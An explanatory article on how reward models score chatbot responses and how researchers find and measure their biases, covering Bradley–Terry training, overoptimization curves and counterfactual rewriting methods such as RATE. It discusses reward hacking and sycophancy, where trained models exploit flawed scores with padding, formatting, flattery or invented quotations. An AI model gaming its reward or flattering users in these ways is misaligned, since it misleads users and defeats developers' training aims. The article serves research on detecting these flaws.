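# Finding and describing reward model biases in natural language

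## What a reward model is and why its preferences are hard to read

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, called the score or reward. Companies that build chatbots use it late in training. A language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of response that score highly. The score is supposed to track how much people would like the response, but it often also tracks other things, such as length, bold type or agreement with the user. Researchers call it a bias when a reward model gives higher scores for a property that people do not want. Since early 2026, several groups have tried to find such biases automatically and describe each one in an ordinary sentence. For example, in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026)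 found that, on many conversational prompts, a leading open reward model scores responses higher when they have extra spaces between the words.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on comparisons between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how this was done for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response. The researchers then took a language model, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the network to output a single number.

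A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 ties that number to the comparisons:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of two responses to one prompt, and σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, it minimises −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the response the person chose and r_l is the score of the other. This loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2, so the network learns mostly from pairs it ranks wrongly.

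The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.8 means little on its own. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scale so that their contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. The labels are also noisy. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of people from the training group with 72.4% accuracy (69.6% for people outside it). Under those conditions, a reward model can easily keep a habit that helps on slightly more pairs than it hurts.

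The score then becomes a training signal. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model so that its responses score higher. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a reward of this form:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀ is the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning began. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is used because the scores are least reliable on text unlike the reward model's training data. A simpler way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that scores highest.

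### What one number leaves out

Suppose a user asks how to get limescale out of a kettle. Response A is 40 words of plain prose and scores 1.2. Response B is 120 words long, opens by praising the question, puts the steps in a numbered list, and scores 2.8. The formula gives B an 83% chance of being preferred, but the scores alone don't explain why.

Perhaps the reward model gives 0.02 points per word, since 80 extra words would make exactly 1.6. Perhaps it gives 1.6 points for the list and nothing for length. Or it gives 2.0 for the list and takes off 0.4 for the praise, in which case B won in spite of its opening. B might also just contain better advice. Every one of these accounts fits the two scores, and a thousand more pairs would not separate them if the long responses were always the ones with lists. (A real network need not add up points like this at all. What it gives for a list may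 depend on the prompt.)

Anyone studying a reward model has either black-box or white-box access to it. With black-box access, they can only submit prompts and responses and read the scores. With white-box access, they can also read the activations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute between the text and the score. A typical reward model computes the score as a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, so white-box access reveals every number that goes into the sum, but not what each one represents. Wang and colleagues needed only black-box access, while Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) worked on the activations in *One Bias After Another*. Black-box methods have the advantage of also working on models whose owners do not release the weights.

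### Reward hacking, and who decides what counts as a mistake

All this matters more because models are trained to raise the score, which is an imperfect measure of what people want. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but moves the models' outputs further from what people actually want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in an artificial setting. Human labels are expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the human and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices and optimised language models against those proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling the curve was close to

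gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from its starting point) and α and β are constants fitted to the data, this β being unrelated to the penalty above. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Everything past that point is what *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as overoptimization, a regime where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. The drift penalty did not cure the problem in these experiments. It acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

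A curve like this shows a developer how much has gone wrong, but not which property of the text is responsible. Finding that property can take a long time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT‑5.1. Users had complained of an overfamiliar tone, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins asked for the words to be included in the check that followed. Staff traced the habit only some model versions later, to a reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, that signal tended to score responses with "goblin" or "gremlin" above responses to the same problem without them. OpenAI does not say whether a reward model trained on human comparisons produced the signal, so this may not be reward model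 bias in the strict sense. It does show the usual order of events, in which people notice the behaviour first and find its cause in the reward later.

Finding the cause beforehand requires a standard for what people want. Asking people about every candidate is slow and costly, so researchers use a judge, a language model that compares two responses in place of a human. Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. They expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as it is capable and broadly aligned with human values. But a judge's preferences can still differ from people's. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT‑4 Turbo pairs of responses that differed in a single formatting pattern. It picked the version with emojis 86.75% of the time and the version with a link 87.25% of the time, while people showed neither preference in the human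 data they examined. A search that relied on that judge would have missed a reward model's bias toward emojis. Newer judges may well be better, but their preferences still need to be checked against people's.

### Biases that people found by hand

Length was one of the first biases researchers suspected. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, worried that longer summaries would be preferred just for their length. They restricted the length of the reference summaries in their data and corrected for length afterwards, and the preference for their model's summaries over human-written ones dropped by about 5%, to roughly 65%. Later papers kept reporting that reinforcement learning made responses longer, and mostly attributed this to PPO.

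*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer responses. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins of similar length and measured how much the reward improved within each bin. On WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers, only 2% of the total gain came from within the bins; the rest came from moving to longer responses. The within-bin share was 27% on a dialogue dataset and 53% on technical questions. They then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. Responses trained this way beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward had a win rate one point higher than the real reward model's. Language models simulated the annotators in these comparisons,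 and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that these simulated annotators may favour length themselves.

Sycophancy, the habit of seeking approval by telling users what they want to hear, also began as a conjecture. Ajeya Cotra raised it in 2021, and Ethan Perez and colleagues demonstrated it in simple tests a year later. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the preference data. GPT‑4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 properties, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs, and a regression predicted the human choice from those labels. Using only these 23 plain descriptions, it was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive properties. But agreement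 with the user's stated views and agreement with their implied views were two separate properties, and they were so correlated that the researchers did not trust the separate estimates and reported them together.

They also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a response that endorsed the user's mistake above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. But the agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 attempts, as ranked by a related reward model, so the two kinds of response differed in detail and polish as well as agreement. Corrections that explained the mistake usually won, but they lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three preference datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest margins often occurred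 where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Zhang and colleagues counted seven formatting patterns in preferred and dispreferred responses, then built 200 pairs for each of six of them by deleting the pattern from one copy. One open reward model chose the version with bold text 95.5% of the time, where a model with no preference would choose it about 50% of the time. A successor, retrained on data meant to remove several other biases, still chose bold 77.5% of the time, and its preference for lists had grown from 68.5% to 84%. Rewarding bold text in only 0.7% of the training pairs raised a reward model's preference for it from 57.5% to 88%, and a developer skimming the dataset could easily miss such a small share.

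In all three cases, a person thought of the bias and an experiment confirmed it. Other work tested longer lists. Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested 15 attributes they had written in advance (an attribute is, roughly, a described property that a text either has or lacks), and as late as April 2026, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) started from five fixed style biases. Testing a fixed list can only reveal biases that are already on it, and nobody would have thought to include goblins.

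In February 2026, Wang and colleagues treated writing the list of candidate biases as a research problem in its own right and had language models propose and refine the candidates. Others have followed. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses 50 response pairs scored by one reward model to identify six suspected biases, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for text classifiers. Without being told what to look for, the method also recovered known patterns of length, formatting and apologetic refusal from RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models. That experiment involved no reward model, so the patterns describe the dataset and only suggest what a model trained on such data might have learned.

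The old biases persist in recent reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five models, four of them recent and near the top of the rankings, on questions with known answers. All five favoured confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. All five were also sycophantic, preferring answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they otherwise got right. The figure was 31% for Skywork-V2-8B, then the leader on RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues found that the same model still preferred bold text, and that it preferred lists on how-to questions but not on a broad mix of prompts. The oldest of the five models rewards long answers, while several of the newer ones penalise them, sometimes enough to put a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to counter length bias, and seem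 to have overcorrected.

So even "this reward model favours long responses", one of the most familiar sentences in the field, is true of some reward models and the opposite of the truth for others. Finding such sentences automatically raises two questions. The first is how two kinds of search differ in what they find and miss. A researcher can search for the sentences directly and test them using only the reward model's scores, or can search its activations for features (directions that researchers treat as single units of explanation) and then describe them in words. The second question is when a sentence counts as a correct description. On prompts about invented events, the search by Wang and colleagues found a preference for brief quotations attributed to a named official, with no citation. When they wrote a broader sentence by hand, about made-up detail in general, the reward model favoured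 that too, so it is unclear which sentence describes what it rewards.

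## Attributes, preferences and biases defined

Checking a claim such as "this reward model favours invented quotations" requires first deciding which responses contain one. Wang and colleagues therefore define an attribute as a description paired with a classifier, which reads a response and returns yes or no. They write A(y) = 1 if the response y has the attribute and A(y) = 0 if it does not.

Even "length" needs a test like this. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* measures it in characters, Zhang and colleagues count words, and Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, count tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A researcher also has to pick a cutoff to turn any of these counts into a yes or no. Looser descriptions need a language model as the classifier. For example, one of Wang and colleagues'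 candidates was the use of technical vocabulary from cognitive psychology. GPT‑5 mini, their classifier, found it in 13.3% of ordinary responses to questions about the assistant's own consciousness.

The classifier fixes one reading of a description, so two researchers who use it are at least testing the same thing. But it does not make a vague description precise, and a language model may read the description differently from a person. Small changes in wording also matter. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) point out that "more helpful" and "more helpful, providing additional relevant information" are different attributes. They also let the classifier see the prompt, because a recipe is a helpful reply to a question about cooking but not to one about history.

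### Two averages

To measure a preference, Wang and colleagues take a prompt x from a set of prompts U and a response y from a mixture of six language models. They then need two versions of the response, y₁ with the attribute and y₀ without it, that differ in nothing else. This is a counterfactual pair (a language model does the editing, with errors that need checks of their own). They score both versions with the reward model, show both to the judge, and average over many prompts and responses:

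R(A) = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers y₁ to y₀

On the right of the first line, R is the reward model. R(A) is the bias strength, the average number of points that the attribute adds to the score. R(A) is 0 when the attribute makes no difference to the score on average, and J(A) is 0.5 when the judge has no preference between versions with and without it. An attribute is a bias when R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. For example, on questions about political events and figures, tripling the spaces between words added between 1.00 and 1.27 points on average, depending on which of three language models did the editing, and the judge preferred the triple-spaced version in 2% of pairs.

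The name "bias strength" is a little misleading, since R(A) alone only measures a preference. A large R(A) for "answers the question correctly" would be desirable. The definition also covers attributes that a reward model wrongly penalizes, because any attribute can be negated. For example, if the reward model gives lower scores to responses that cite a source, and the judge prefers citations, then "does not cite a source" is a bias.

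### Why not just compare the responses that already exist?

Wang and colleagues give another definition in an appendix, which needs no editing. For each prompt, take the average score of the responses that happen to have the attribute, subtract the average score of those that don't, and then average over prompts:

R′(A) = average over x of { mean of R(x, y) where A(y) = 1, minus mean of R(x, y) where A(y) = 0 }

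They call this definition natural but do not use it, because many attributes are too rare to sample. Five of the 17 candidates in their final test, including triple spacing, never appeared in the unedited responses, so there was nothing to average.

R′(A) can have the wrong sign even when the attribute is common. Suppose 100 responses explain how to remove limescale from a kettle, and half of them end with a safety warning. Careful writers add warnings, so 40 of the 50 responses with a warning are thorough, compared with 10 of the 50 without one. Suppose also that the reward model gives thorough responses 3 points and thin ones 0, then subtracts half a point for a warning. The responses with a warning average 2.4 − 0.5 = 1.9 points and the others average 0.6, so R′(A) is +1.3. But adding a warning to any given response lowers its reward by half a point, so R(A) is −0.5.

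Both numbers are correct, but they predict different things. Under best-of-n sampling with n = 4, the share of selected responses with a warning would rise from 50% to about 59%, because thorough responses usually include a warning. With n = 20, the samples would nearly always include a thorough response without a warning, and the share would fall to about 12%. Reinforcement learning selects strongly and also produces new combinations of properties, which is a good reason to care more about R(A).

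The two kinds of estimate also differ on real reward models. Reber and colleagues compared a causal estimate, made from edited responses, with a "naive" one, the difference in average score between responses with and without an attribute. Across several reward models that ranked highly at the time, the naive estimates were much larger than the causal ones for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for positive sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from the naive method.

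Their naive estimate also pools responses to different prompts, although, as *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains, only score differences within one prompt are meaningful. If every response about kettles scored 10 points higher, any attribute common in those responses would look valuable. R′(A) subtracts scores within each prompt, so the 10 points cancel.

R(A) also leaves open whether to measure the effect of adding an attribute to responses that lack it or removing it from responses that have it. The two can change the score by different amounts, and Reber and colleagues found that their averages can differ substantially. Wang and colleagues mostly measure the effect of adding, since their sampled responses usually lack the attribute and can serve as y₀ unchanged.

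### Reading a gap in points

On prompts from users who firmly believe a misconception, triple spacing adds 0.41 points on average. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, and a gap of 2.52 to about 93%.

These conversions are exact for a single pair, but they can mislead when applied to an average. Take three pairs in which the attribute changes the score by −0.5, −0.5 and +4. The mean gap is 1.0, which converts to 73%. Converting each gap first gives 38%, 38% and 98%, which average 58%. The reward model scores the version with the attribute higher in only one of the three pairs. A positive R(A) can therefore come from a few large increases even when the attribute lowers the score in most pairs.

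Other researchers measure how often the version with the attribute gets the higher score. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this share of pairs the skew rate, and Zhang and colleagues report a similar win rate. The win rate in the example would be 33%. Unlike R(A), a win rate treats a score gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 10, so it loses information about how strongly training will push the model toward or away from the attribute.

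Win rates are safer than R(A) for comparing reward models. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten makes R(A) ten times as large, even though the model still ranks every pair the same way. Reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores, so an R(A) of 1 may be a strong preference in one and a weak preference in another. Reber and colleagues standardised the effects before comparing several reward models, meaning they measured each effect relative to the typical spread of scores.

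### Preferences that did not come from the labels

A bias in a reward model sometimes, but not always, comes from a mistake in the human comparisons it learned from. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from the training data of four open reward models. When only one of the two responses had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Their preference for jargon was much weaker, at 54.4%.

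The reward models' tilt was much stronger than the one in the data. In a test with 100 counterfactual pairs per attribute and three human votes on each pair, their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs. Averaged over five attributes (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), the correlation between having more of the attribute and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Training may have amplified the slight tilt in the data, but these correlations can't show that the tilt was the cause.

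A reward model can also retain a preference that its reward training data does not support. Before Zhang and colleagues added any biased examples, their reward model already slightly favoured bold text, although they had deleted every training pair that contained it. Stronger evidence comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which compares reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. The researchers scored every token in the vocabulary as a possible response and found systematic differences in values between the families. The differences persisted when they trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data. The researchers traced these differences to the probabilities that the original language models gave to words before any reward training.

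If annotators reliably picked flattering answers, a reward model that learned to favour flattery would model its labels accurately, but it would still be biased by Wang and colleagues' definition if the judge disliked flattery. A positive R(A) with a low J(A) therefore doesn't show a developer where to look for the cause, and cleaning the labels might fix the bias or have no effect.

### Two hard cases

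Adding "Hope this helps!" to the end of a response about debugging Python raises the reward model's score by about 0.9 points. The judge gave responses with the phrase a win rate of exactly 0.50 with each of the three editing models. The reward model prefers the phrase, but this preference is not a bias under the definition, because the judge does not disprefer it.

Zhang and colleagues expect an unbiased reward model to split evenly, so they would count a 0.9-point gap, which corresponds to a 71% preference, as a bias. Their standard suits a phrase that adds nothing, but it works less well for formatting that people like. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, models chose the version with list structure 89.5% of the time, which is a severe bias if the target is 50%. Yet reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too.

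A reward model that adds 0.9 points to a response's score for including "Hope this helps!" is flawed. Zhang and colleagues note that a language model in training can change its format much more easily than it can improve its content, so it may well end up adding the phrase to every response. A judge that sees only one pair of responses at a time can't detect this repetition.

One attribute that sounds like good practice reads, in part, "If the topic is causing distress, suggest speaking with a mental health professional". It adds between 2.46 and 3.20 points, but the judge prefers the version with the suggestion in only 17% to 26% of pairs, so the preference is a large bias by the definition.

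This is because the prompts all come from people who want the assistant to confirm a conspiracy theory. Wang and colleagues print three of the pairs, about aircraft contrails, a stolen election and the rapper Tupac hiding in Cuba, and none of the users shows any distress. In one pair, the original response was "I can't help with that." The edited version adds that if this is causing distress, the user should consider speaking with a mental health professional. A judge would understandably find that worse, and a user might find it insulting.

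The result does not apply to users who really are distressed. A developer who read only the description and trained the reward model to penalise such suggestions everywhere could do them real harm.

### Whose disapproval?

Unlike R(A), J(A) can't be measured without a view about what is good. Wang and colleagues note that their setup works with any two models to find attributes that one favors and the other disfavors, even if neither model is better. A bias is therefore formally a disagreement between a reward model and a judge, and calling it the reward model's mistake requires a reason to trust the judge more.

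The researchers expect any capable and broadly aligned judge to be adequate, but they also checked the results by hand. They print 15 randomly chosen pairs, three for each of five biases, so that readers can check that the edited versions are worse. In most pairs the edited version is clearly worse, for example because it adds triple spaces or an invented quotation from a newspaper editor.

But people might reasonably disagree about whose interests the judge should represent. A lay summary of Wang and colleagues' paper describes the flawed answers as "worse for users". One of the biases, however, is a habit of mentioning the slips that get people caught, in replies to requests such as how to sneak into a sold-out concert. The user would probably be glad of the information. The people who run the concert would not be, and with two of the three editing models the judge sided with them in more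 than three quarters of pairs. (With the third, it preferred the version with the tips 57% of the time.)

The judge can also be flawed, as GPT‑4 Turbo was with emojis. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT‑4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. On questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy, these models chose the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time. People and the reward models both chose it roughly half the time. If one of these judges were the reference, J(A) for sycophancy would be around 0.8, so sycophancy could never count as a bias.

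A manual check does not catch this kind of error. A person reviews only the attributes that the search flagged, so they can remove one that the judge wrongly rejected but never see one that it wrongly approved. None of the three was Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge that Wang and colleagues used, which may be less easily swayed by flattery. The cheapest safeguard would be to collect human votes on a sample of attributes that both the reward model and the judge prefer.

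### The prompts are part of the claim

Before looking for unknown biases, Wang and colleagues ran a sanity check on formatting preferences of the kind Zhang and colleagues had documented. They told the editing models to change neither the facts nor any other formatting, and measured R(A) for Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model they studied most closely. Putting a response into a list added a negligible 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts, but 2.30 points on how-to questions, equivalent to a probability of about 91% that the list version is preferred.

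Even on how-to questions the preference may not be a bias, because a list is a sensible way to set out steps.

The preference for triple spacing varies even more. Wang and colleagues first found it on political questions and then measured it on all 20 of their prompt topics, some of which appear below.

| Topic of the prompts | Points added by triple spacing |
|---|---|
| Wants a conspiracy theory confirmed | +2.37 |
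| Asks about the assistant's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Asks for an opinion on politics | +1.39 |
| Asks how to do an everyday task | +0.25 |
| Asks for help debugging Python | −2.20 |
| Asks for a short explanation of a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Asks for a draft of a workplace email | −3.68 |

The sign is positive for 13 topics and negative for seven. With equal weight on each topic, the 20 figures average just 0.07. The reward model's preferences about spacing are substantial but differ in direction between topics, so someone who measured only the average would wrongly conclude that it has no preference.

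The relevant average depends on the prompts that the developer will train on. Wang and colleagues had a language model write their prompts from 20 short topic summaries, and they acknowledge that real users may ask different things. The responses matter too. Theirs came from six models, some of them small and quick to refuse. A language model in training may never write anything like the edited versions, and then it would not learn the bias. A careful statement of the spacing result would therefore include the prompts, the models that wrote the responses and the judge. For example, on political questions with responses from those six models, Skywork-V2-8B scores triple-spaced text more than a point higher on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never prefers it.

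## Testing a description by rewriting responses

Counterfactual pairs almost never occur naturally, so researchers make them. They ask a language model, the rewriter, to add the attribute to a response and change nothing else. The difference between the reward model's scores for the two versions is one measurement of the attribute's effect. A few hundred measurements on different prompts give an average and a margin of error.

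How well rewriting works depends on the attribute. A rewriter only has to append three words to make a response end with "Hope this helps!", and Wang and colleagues measured similar effects of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.88 points with their three rewriters. Making a response use the vocabulary of cognitive psychology requires reworking whole sentences, and the effects measured with the same three rewriters varied more, at 2.22, 0.42 and 0.24 points.

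### Fifteen attributes written in advance

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, used rewriting to explain a reward model's individual choices between two responses to the same prompt. GPT‑4o rewrote each response 15 times, once for each attribute on a list that included clarity, harmlessness, verbosity and avoiding the question. It made the preferred response worse on the attribute and the other response better. To keep the edits local, it first identified the words relevant to the attribute and then centred its edits on them. Without this step, it changed noticeably more of the text.

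If a rewrite reversed the reward model's choice, the researchers considered the attribute strongly relevant to that choice. An attribute's preference flip rate is the share of pairs in which this happens. They measured it for three small open reward models, using up to 500 pairs from each of three datasets. On most of the data, the attributes ranked in a similar order for all three models. The main exception was a dataset about harmful requests, where one model's choices depended most on harmlessness, avoiding the question, neutrality and the handling of personal information. That model was the only one of the three trained on the dataset, so the flip rates reflected a real difference between the models.

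One rewrite led to a more pointed test. In an example about betting on dog fights, GPT‑4o had made a response less appropriate by inserting the words "the hell", and the score went up. Jiang and colleagues collected 110 responses along the lines of "What do you mean?" that GPT‑4o had altered in this way. A reward model with 1.4 billion parameters preferred the rude version 75% of the time, and two smaller ones did so 51% and 56% of the time. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters chose it 30% and 15% of the time. (The 15% belongs to an earlier model from Skywork, the developer of Skywork-V2-8B.)

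That result is easy to trust because the edit is two words long. The flip rates for the 15 attributes are harder to interpret. The prompt told GPT‑4o to make the response better or worse overall, as well as on the attribute in question, so a flip attributed to clarity may be due to something else that got worse. Flips also depend on how far apart the two responses' scores were to begin with. In about 61% of pairs from a dataset of long responses, none of the 15 improvements raised the losing response's score above the winner's. If the gap was two points, improving an attribute could add a full point without causing a flip. R(A) avoids this problem because it compares each response with its own rewrite and records the size of the difference in score.

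### What else the rewriter changes

R(A) does not avoid the other problem, off-target changes, which are any differences a rewrite introduces besides the change to the intended attribute. Language models make many such changes, including correcting spelling, tidying lists and completing unfinished thoughts.

Reber and colleagues told GPT‑4o to change "nothing" except the attribute, but it still changed other things. In one original response, the assistant said it did not understand the term "task rabbit" and asked the user to clarify. When told to make the sentiment positive, GPT‑4o opened with "Certainly!" and explained what the service does. The score rose from 0.077 to 0.108 on this reward model's narrow scale. But the rewrite had also replaced a question with an answer, so comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of the positive tone.

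Collecting more pairs does not correct for a rewriter that always fixes typos, because averaging removes random errors, not ones that recur in every pair. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can also favour the style of a particular language model, so even a flawlessly edited response may gain or lose points just for sounding like the rewriter.

### Rewriting twice

The method that Reber and colleagues propose, RATE, deals with this by adding a second rewrite. Take a response y without the attribute. The rewriter adds the attribute, giving y⁺, and then removes it again, giving y⁺⁻. The obvious estimate compares the rewrite with the original, while RATE compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite:

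single-rewrite estimate = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y)

double-rewrite estimate = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁺⁻)

Suppose a badly spelled answer about removing limescale scores 1.0. The rewriter adds a safety warning and, without being asked, corrects the spelling, which raises the score to 1.8. It then removes the warning, and the score falls to 1.5. The single-rewrite estimate of the warning's effect is 0.8, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.3. The double-rewrite estimate excludes the 0.5 gained from the corrected spelling because it compares two versions that both have that correction. For a response that already has the attribute, the rewriter removes the attribute and then restores it.

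To test RATE on an attribute whose true effect they knew, Reber and colleagues chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT‑4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the new version scored −5.6. When GPT‑4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, whereas RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers misspelled more of the words, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

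A second test, of whether length affects a sentiment classifier, gave a less striking result. Both estimates were close to zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive. The two estimates also differed significantly for actual reward models. The extra rewrite is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's off-target changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's own effect without interacting with it.

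Either assumption can fail. The first fails for warnings because adding one lengthens a response and removing it shortens the response, so the effect of length stays in the estimate however many times the rewriter repeats the process. The second fails if, for example, a warning raises the score more in a sloppy answer than in a tidy one. RATE compares two tidied versions, so it would measure only the warning's effect in tidy text. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the proof only to show that imperfect rewrites can work in principle.

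Rewriting a response twice also fails to restore some attributes. One original response asked, in a neutral tone, whether the user wanted clothes folded to the same size or perfectly square. After GPT‑4o rewrote it to be positive and then negative, the response asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". The researchers looked for such cases by reading samples, and they concede that the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgment.

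Bharadwaj and colleagues also rewrote twice, so neither response in their pairs is an untouched original.

### Checks on single rewrites

Wang and colleagues generally rewrite a response only once, to save money, and compare the rewrite with the unedited response. They rely on careful instructions and on checks of the finished pairs.

The rewriter is told to make a minimal edit that keeps the approximate length, style and tone, and not to correct mistakes or make other improvements unless the attribute requires it. The ban on other improvements is meant to prevent the habit that Reber and colleagues observed. The search for candidate biases also avoids attributes that would need major changes. Three models from different companies (GPT‑5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) did the rewriting for the final tests, because they were thought less likely to make the same mistakes.

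GPT‑5 mini checked whether the rewrites had the attribute the rewriters were told to add, and found it in more than 90% of them for 16 of the 17 candidates. The exception was a candidate about TikTok ideas, "Uses long, multi-sentence bullets or paragraphs", at 77.3%. The unedited responses served as the versions without the attribute, which is a weakness because some already had it. For the TikTok candidate, 29.7% did, so the attribute may have been absent before and present after in as few as 48% of pairs. For another candidate, about praising the user's vigilance, a third of the unedited responses had the attribute. Pairs whose original already has the attribute probably make an effect look smaller than it is, because the rewriter has little left to add.

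GPT‑5 mini also graded a sample of pairs from 1 to 10 on whether they differed only in the intended attribute. Depending on the rewriter, 95% to 99% of pairs got a 9 or a 10. GPT‑5 mini was one of the rewriters, so it graded some of its own pairs, and these scored highest by a small margin.

As a further check, a language model looked at the original responses and their rewrites and guessed which attribute the rewriter had been told to add. Another model rated 93% of the 255 guesses as having essentially or exactly the same meaning as the true descriptions. If the rewriters had been making large unrelated changes, some guesses should have described those instead.

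Finally, Wang and colleagues checked whether the three rewriters led to similar results. They compared the distributions of score differences for four of the 17 candidates and found most of them reasonably close. The average effects for all 17 agree less closely across rewriters. Some of these averages appear below, in points added to the score.

| Attribute | GPT‑5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
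|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | +1.27 | +1.20 | +1.00 |
| Quotes a named official without a citation | +1.29 | +1.24 | +1.10 |
| Claims to have run a search and reports findings | +2.68 | +0.19 | +0.67 |
| Encourages gathering evidence for a conspiracy theory | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 |
| Uses long bullets for TikTok ideas | +6.37 | +0.27 | +0.99 |

GPT‑5 mini's edits produced the largest effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with the six or so expected if no rewriter had an advantage. One likely reason is that the search used only GPT‑5 mini, again to save money. A search that keeps the attributes with the highest measured effects tends to keep those its own rewriter exaggerates. GPT‑5 mini may also add more of whatever it is asked for. Either way, the figures from the other two rewriters are probably more reliable.

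### What the checks can miss

These checks answer the concern behind RATE to a fair extent. The printed pairs look clean, and in most of them the rewriter only added a sentence or a phrase. The results for triple spacing are also evidence against a large, constant bonus for rewritten text. Such a bonus would raise the score on every topic, but triple spacing lowers it on seven of the 20.

A rewriter's smaller habits could still pass the grading. A grade of 9 allows minor changes that the attribute did not strictly need, but changes that look minor to a grader may still affect the reward model's score. Skywork-V2-8B can add more than a point for spaces alone. Using three rewriters protects against a habit that only one of them has, but if all three tidy up punctuation, their results will all be wrong in the same direction.

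A second rewrite would show how much this matters. Each rewriter would remove the attribute it had just added, and the researchers would compare the new response's score with the original's. If the two scores matched on average, the researchers could keep the single-rewrite estimates. This would take one more edit and one more score for each pair, but no extra calls to the judge, which Wang and colleagues name as their main expense.

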